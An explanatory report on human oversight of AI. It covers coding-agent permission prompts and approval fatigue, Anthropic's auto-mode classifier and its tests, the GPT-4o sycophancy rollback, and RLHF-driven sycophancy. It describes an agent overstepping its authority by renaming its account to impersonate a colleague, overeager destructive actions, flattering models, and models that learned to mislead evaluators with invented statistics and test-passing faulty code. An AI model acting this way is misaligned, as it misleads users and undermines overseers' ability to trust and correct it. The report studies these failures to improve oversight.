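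With such records, a clinic could detect a decline in a large group of doctors much sooner than in one doctor. By a standard calculation, it would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. In the first three months of the Polish study, each doctor contributed about 42 examinations. Tests on recorded videos with known polyps would need fewer patients, but they wouldn't measure how carefully a doctor moves the camera.

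Practice without the aid may also lead doctors to miss some adenomas. If the pooled trial results hold, about 8 in every 100 patients examined without the aid have a usually small adenoma that the doctor would have found only with it. A doctor who switched the aid off for one examination in ten would miss such adenomas in about 8 of every 1,000 patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much skill the practice preserves, which the studies so far do not show. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

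## Permission prompts in coding agents and the automated check that replaced them

A coding agent does the work itself and asks its user for permission along the way, unlike a polyp detector, which leaves the examination to the doctor. Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, had been approving almost everything it asked to do. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that the agent would by default stop asking about most actions and have a second AI model check them instead.

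### What the agent does and when it asks

A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools. The user describes a task, such as repairing a payment page. The agent reads files, changes them, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step, sometimes hundreds of times. With manual approval, Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, because that changes nothing, but before it modifies a file or runs a command, it stops and shows the action to the user, who approves or rejects it. This is the fifth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the system acts only if the user approves.

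Checking the finished code would not replace these prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code.

To be reliable, a coding agent must also stay within what the user authorised. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish task completion, where the goal is met at the end, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent was authorised to take every action. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns without a reply. A reply would not have made the run policy-compliant,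 because nobody had authorised the agent to alter the user directory.

### Why users approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. People who answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

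The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful user would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were harmless. The contrast with plans is weak evidence too, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Users' settings are stronger evidence, because many users had turned off the prompts before Anthropic did. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission prompts.

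Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions with little scrutiny. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other developers was similar, at 67 percent.

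Developers who knew of the risks were not more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without close review. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in the code were more careful with four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands. All the data are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

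Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* puts the share at over 40 percent among users with at least 750 sessions and reports that interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that some of them may simply have changed a default setting to suit their preferences.

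More interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic also tested its classifier, the AI model that decides which actions to block in the new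 automatic mode, on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of commands early in a session, but about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a wrong approval could not damage anything of their own, so they probably read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent is a difference between separate groups of people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check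 blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm. Still, real users would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the classifier.

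The published figures also show whether people and the classifier miss the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
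| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the two checks were independent, testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6 percent) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they blocked only 6. Of all commands, 10.4 percent got past both checks, compared with 9.5 percent if the checks were independent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 100 such studies, assuming the commands were unrelated. The result is less certain if the vendor used only a few different commands.

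The commands that got past the classifier were therefore harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. With the tester as the second check, the degree of dependence in the THERP formula is about 0.6, above the level that nuclear analysts call high. This dependence makes little practical difference because the testers caught so few commands of any kind. Having testers read every command the classifier allowed would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

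Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. By this grading, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the automatic ones involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. But users of the two modes may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in automatic mode, that mode would have a lower percentage even at the same risk.

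### How the classifier decides what the user authorised

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check as it stood in March 2026. Tools that can't change anything run without being checked. Edits to files inside the project also skip the check, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web access and changes to files outside the project.

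The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action. It checks the action against more than 20 rules on matters such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside and disabling security features. Then it looks for exceptions to the rules, and finally for evidence that the user authorised the action.

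The classifier is supposed to treat only what the user asked for as authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer. It also has instructions to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

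The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent's arguments nor text on a web page could lead the classifier to a bad decision. Because the two models work from partly different information, their errors should be less dependent on each other. They may still make some of the same errors, since the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent. The restriction also makes some actions harder to check. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

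Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on ordinary actions by its employees and on "overeager" actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would have approved.

| | After the quick decision | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (out of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (out of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a set of proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

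When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, harmless work would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 actions, so a session that reaches 20 much sooner probably has a real problem. But the user, like Waymo's assistants, can correct only what the software refers to her, so she can't stop an action beforehand if the classifier wrongly allows it.

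The classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions. At Gusto, which uses the automatic mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block, and Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, however, false alarms alone would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 harmless actions.

Users and their employers keep some of the authority. A user can return to manual approval at any time, and an administrator can fix the mode for a whole organisation or turn the automatic mode off. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the automatic mode is now the starting mode on every plan, but a project's settings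 file can't switch it on. A project's author therefore can't loosen the checks on someone else's computer this way.

### An independent test with unclear instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs, such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service, and varied how clearly the request was worded, how many objects it could affect and how risky the setting was. An AI model then judged which of the agent's 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and people verified its judgements. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 115 (81 percent) got through. The automatic mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

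Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. The other 93 were edits to project files, which the automatic mode allows without a check. Based on the published rates, these edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier still missed 70 percent of the unauthorised actions that reached it.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic took its 52 actions from real sessions, where an employee had refused each one or somebody had flagged it later, so many were probably clear violations. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, so the right answer depended on what the user meant, which the classifier had to infer. The 81 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often the automatic mode fails in everyday work, but it does show where the mode is weak. The miss rate was highest, at 94 percent, for actions with the narrowest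 reach, and the classifier was better at flagging a mass deletion than the deletion of one wrong item.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it before and after one round of improvements, and the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

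In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in automatic mode. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted to see more independent confirmation.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

A permission check can't catch errors that an agent makes while staying within its authority. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such errors themselves. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not reveal. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only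 basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79 percent of their failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond running the required tests, for example by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. But their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant. In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Trying it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but trying it with a cancelled charge would not.

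A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that second figure comes from just six people. Overall success rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. The feedback, more practice, or both may explain the rise.

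Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate also ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, so the average of 39 percent is a poor guide to how often developers miss defects in real projects.

The automatic mode could make silent defects a bigger or smaller problem. Anthropic says its users at companies submit about 25 percent more sets of changes, which gives reviewers more code in which to miss a defect. But developers who no longer answer prompts may have more time to review it.

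### Spending limited attention

If people can review only a limited number of actions, an agent should ask only about those where a person's answer is most valuable. This is called selective escalation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models it with 125 actions. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones, and passes the rest to a person. In the model, this person makes no mistakes at first. After a certain number of reviews, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

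A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through, but escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then misses dangerous ones. With a reviewer who stays fresh for 25 reviews, 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates everything, but only 42 percent when it escalates 64 percent of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed, since no people took part. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent early in a session. Fewer prompts might have kept the testers at that rate, but would probably not have raised it much.

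Selective escalation might still improve on that by raising the share of prompts that involve dangerous actions. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier flags 89 percent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only these would answer about 490 prompts instead of 100,000, and almost one in five would involve a dangerous action. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would then miss a smaller share of the dangerous actions they review.

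In Anthropic's study, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If users answered the flagged prompts in the same way, giving them the final decision would cut the catch rate from 89 to 13 percent. Anthropic's design makes this less likely by returning a blocked action to the agent first, although Anthropic's stated reason for doing so is to avoid interrupting people.

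When a system escalates fewer cases, the supervisor may also take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested showing clinicians an AI's advice only when the AI was confident. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63 percent of the time without advice, 53 percent with it, and 62 percent when the system withheld uncertain advice. But withholding advice also led clinicians to miss more conditions, possibly because they took the silence as reassurance. A user whose coding agent rarely asks for permission might make the same mistake.

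The agent could also learn from its user when to ask. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe an agent that asks less often about the kinds of change a developer has approved before and more often about the kinds she has refused. They tested it on 11 operations with simulated developers. With a cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that an AI judge classified as needing approval, and about two others. Claude Code, which was given the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four.

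This approach is weak because an approval shows trust only if the user has read what she approved. A tired user who clicks through every prompt would teach the agent to stop asking, and careless approvals can likewise mislead a developer who uses them as training data.

### Automated approval or better human review

Mitchell and colleagues prefer redesigning the review to accepting that people do it badly. They want developers to add pauses at important points and displays that help reviewers understand what the agent has been doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills.

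Another proposal changes what the user approves. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) criticises permissions that cover a whole tool, because a user who lets the agent list files may also have let it delete them. In the proposed system, she approves a range of actions, such as searches within one project folder. Further searches there run without a prompt, and the system prompts her again if the agent tries to go beyond the folder.

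This has an advantage over a classifier because the user states the limits of her request, so the software doesn't have to guess them. The classifier guessed them badly in the test by Ji and colleagues. Stating limits is also close to what developers say they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent wanted the agent to check in when instructions are ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

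Reversibility alone would not be enough, though. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed agent runs. By its analysis, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

In coding agents, the evidence for automated approval is stronger than the evidence for selective escalation. Anthropic's study has serious limits, but it tested more than 1,000 people, while the support for selective escalation comes mainly from Turan's model and a small test with simulated developers. For routine commands, the classifier is probably safer than permission prompts, given how people actually answer them. The argument may be even stronger for people who can't program, because they can't judge a command however carefully they read it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced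 that it would make the automatic mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic conceded in March that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice works only if users recognise such changes and pay attention to them.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the user and the classifier do different jobs. The user knows what she wants, and the classifier can check the two-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first. She could set the limits in advance, for instance when she approves a plan, and later review the irreversible steps and the finished code, while the classifier checks everything in between. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would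 do. An agent can depart from an approved plan, so the classifier would also have to check each action against the plan.

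## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the choice of whose feedback trains a system

When a user approves or rejects something an AI system does, the decision affects only the task at hand, unless the developer also uses it to train the system. Then it can change what the system does for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to the signals that trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

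### How comparisons become behaviour

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned from a large amount of text. Developers usually go on to train it with a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula:

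P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*))

Here *r* is a reward, not the catch rate as it was earlier. How often people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards. If they prefer *a* in 73 percent of comparisons, its reward is about 1 higher.

The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher rewards, while keeping it fairly close to the model it started from. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

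starting probability × exp(*βr*)

where *β* is the strength of the training.

Developers often combine several rewards. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer that points out the flaw gets 2 points from the main reward, and a flattering answer gets 1. A second reward, based on users' ratings, gives the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 1.5. The table shows what happens as the second reward gets more weight, if the model starts out giving both answers equally often and *β* is 4. All the numbers are invented.

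| Weight of the second reward | Total for the frank answer | Total for the flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% |

The main reward favours the frank answer by the same margin in every row. But once the second reward's weight exceeds two thirds, the flattering answer earns the higher combined reward, and training turns a lead of half a point into a large majority of flattering answers. A model that almost never flattered before this training would change much less, with a starting share of 0.1 percent rising to only about 0.7 percent.

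### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of the user, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the new model on sets of test questions and checked it for safety. Experienced employees talked to it at length, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compared reactions to it with reactions to the existing version. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users liked it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users were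 also more likely to come back to the new model daily.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. It therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it decided to launch.

OpenAI and the reporters differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team that handled ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had thought something was off about the model. Three employees said the team had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it as a reason to stop.

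The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, the company explained in more detail that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This explanation matches what happens in the table above, but it is only an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

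The ratings probably strengthened an existing tendency. OpenAI restored a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Who gave feedback and who could stop the release

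Users gave the ratings that trained the model and the preferences that supported its launch, but they had no authority over its training or release. Expert testers could object, but their objections did not block the release. OpenAI's decision-makers had the authority to stop it, and they trusted the users' reactions more than the testers' doubts.

User feedback also changed after the launch. Trial users had liked the model, but the most vocal users complained about it at once. These were partly different people reacting to different things. A rating usually concerns one answer, and praise may be pleasant once but tiresome or worrying in every answer.

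Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. Testers' doubts should therefore count for more, but OpenAI did not say that a tester could stop a release.

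These changes did not remove the commercial reason to please users. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

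### What people reward when they rate an answer

Later research suggests that OpenAI's users were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions or plans 49 percent more often than the people did. When readers of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

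In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the answers that had made people's judgement worse.

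*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of real conversations that had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. The share was also higher than usual when the user had apparently come to believe something false, but it was well below usual when the user's values or actions had already been distorted. One explanation is that people regret bad advice once they have acted on it, but have no reason to mark down a conversation that left them with a false belief they still hold.

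These findings concern ratings, which affect the chatbot only through the reward model. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user got a higher average reward.

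They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers per question increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Selecting answers this way therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

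Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of half a point would cancel the flattering answer's lead and leave it at its starting share of 50 percent. But the correction requires software that can reliably detect when an answer endorses a mistake, which is difficult because users often only hint at what they believe. The researchers derived the correction mathematically and did not train a chatbot with it.

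### How training can make errors harder to find

Flattery is fairly easy to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval can also produce errors that are harder for people to detect. The experiment used small language models, far less capable than today's, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a demonstration of the effect.

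In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was based on ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program. A pilot study had found that evaluators checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

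Evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it with their own tests. They all earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, reward from similar judgements | Questions, reward from ChatbotArena | Programming |
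|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of work approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong work approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong work approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' work hardly more correct, but the evaluators approved more of it. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59 to 35 percent in the first column. A lower error rate did not make up for this drop, unlike in the earlier example of the improved machine. If the error rate stayed the same, these figures mean that at least 50 percent more errors would get past the evaluators.

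The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented plausible statistics, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

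When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' work improved, and their wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the reward measured, not the training procedure. Developers can often reward correctness in programs or mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but rarely in advice about a quarrel.

The exact percentages depend on the short time limits. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Because the programming reward was designed to copy the evaluators' habits, that part of the study shows what can happen when a model learns from weak checks but doesn't measure how often it happens in commercial training.

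### Choosing whose feedback to use

Several groups could judge a system's work, and each has different information and incentives.

| Source of feedback | What it can see | What it gains by approving or rejecting | Whose errors it is likely to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own goals and situation, but often not whether an answer is true | A pleasant answer, or a finished task | Other users who like agreement or have the same misconception |
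| Hired raters | The question and the answer, usually for a few minutes | Pay, which may depend on speed or accuracy | Other hurried readers |
| Domain experts | Subtle mistakes in their own field | Pay or reputation for careful work | Colleagues with the same training |
| Operators who intervene | The action in context, and sometimes its result | Work that keeps moving, or an accident avoided | The machine, if they accept its view of the situation |
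| Other AI models | Large amounts of text, but little of the user's situation | Nothing directly, but their own training shapes their judgements | Models trained on similar data or feedback |

Collecting more feedback from one group removes only the errors its members do not share. If 60 percent of users prefer a flattering answer, a million ratings will measure that preference precisely but won't correct it.

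Users are the best judges of what they want, which may be enough for a question about style, but someone who asks a factual question based on a misconception will probably judge the answer by that same misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings from the person who asked the question produce more sycophancy than ratings from someone else. They have not tested this, but a developer easily could by having both groups rate the same answers.

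Independent raters would not remove the problem completely. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for the answers' truthfulness. Raters may find such answers kinder even when they don't share the user's beliefs.

Domain experts with enough time come closest to judging whether an answer is correct, but they are too expensive to rate millions of answers. OpenAI instead had its expert testers look for problems that the large-scale measurements had missed. This is a good use of a few experts if someone acts on what they find.

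AI-generated feedback is cheap enough for large-scale training, and a developer can give the rating model explicit rules, such as never rewarding agreement with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using AI feedback because such feedback may avoid human raters' biases. But the models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users more than people did, so a model that rates other models might reward the same behaviour. It might not, though, because recognising flattery in another model's answer is a different task from giving advice. None of these studies compares chatbots trained on human feedback with chatbots trained on AI feedback, so they don't show which source is better.

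AI can also help human raters, for example by criticising an answer or writing tests for a program. Wen and colleagues considered this promising but noted in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A helper model from the same family as the model under review may overlook the same errors, and a rater who relies on it would then approve them more confidently.

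### When silence counts as approval

Operators who supervise a system also produce feedback without rating anything. If an operator stops an action, the developer can treat that action as a bad example. But it is a mistake to treat every action the operator did not stop as a good example, because that trains the system to imitate errors the operator missed.

Such feedback still helps if it rewards correct actions more than wrong ones. Suppose training gives an action one point if the supervisor lets it pass and none if the supervisor intervenes. Correct actions then earn more on average as long as the catch rate for wrong actions is higher than the wrongful intervention rate for correct ones.

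This requirement is much weaker than the one for making the supervised system more reliable. In the earlier example, the supervisor of the improved machine did more harm than good, but his interventions would still be useful as training data, because correct actions would earn a point 99.9 percent of the time and wrong ones 50 percent of the time.

But the requirement applies to each kind of error separately. Suppose a machine makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the supervisor catches 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. He misses 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, or 50 in total. If training removes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, he misses only 45, so the system has improved even though his catch rate has fallen from 50 to 10 percent. But if the subtle errors also increase from 50 to 60, he misses 54, and the system is worse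 than before.

Training a system to avoid interruptions could increase subtle errors if supervisors often interrupt the correct behaviour. For example, a coding agent that stops to ask a question may annoy its user, who tells it to get on with the job. If users interrupt 15 percent of such questions but only 10 percent of the wrong guesses the agent makes instead, the training will favour guessing.

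Active answers can also be false labels. The Waymo assistant's wrong answer about the school bus misled one car, but it could affect many if it were used as a training example.

Developers can reduce the problem by recording whether anyone actually reviewed an action, and treating unreviewed actions as unlabelled rather than good. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and auditing past decisions. The results would show how reliable a given reviewer's approvals are, and the developer could leave out approvals from sessions in which the reviewer missed the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff.

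### How far the feedback loop has been shown

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns into a feedback loop that starts with approval fatigue. If developers count tired users' approvals as successes, training will favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review harder still, so the next approvals are even less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval no longer means that someone has examined the action and found it correct.

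They call the loop "potential" and report no experiment of their own. The evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. Users approve agents' actions with little scrutiny, which Anthropic's study confirmed for paid testers by planting commands. People also rate agreeable answers more highly. Wen and colleagues showed that training on a reward modelled on human judgement can make wrong work harder to detect, but they trained the models only once. To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would have to train an agent on its supervisors' approvals, return it to the same supervisors, and find that over several rounds the supervisors became worse at catching its errors.

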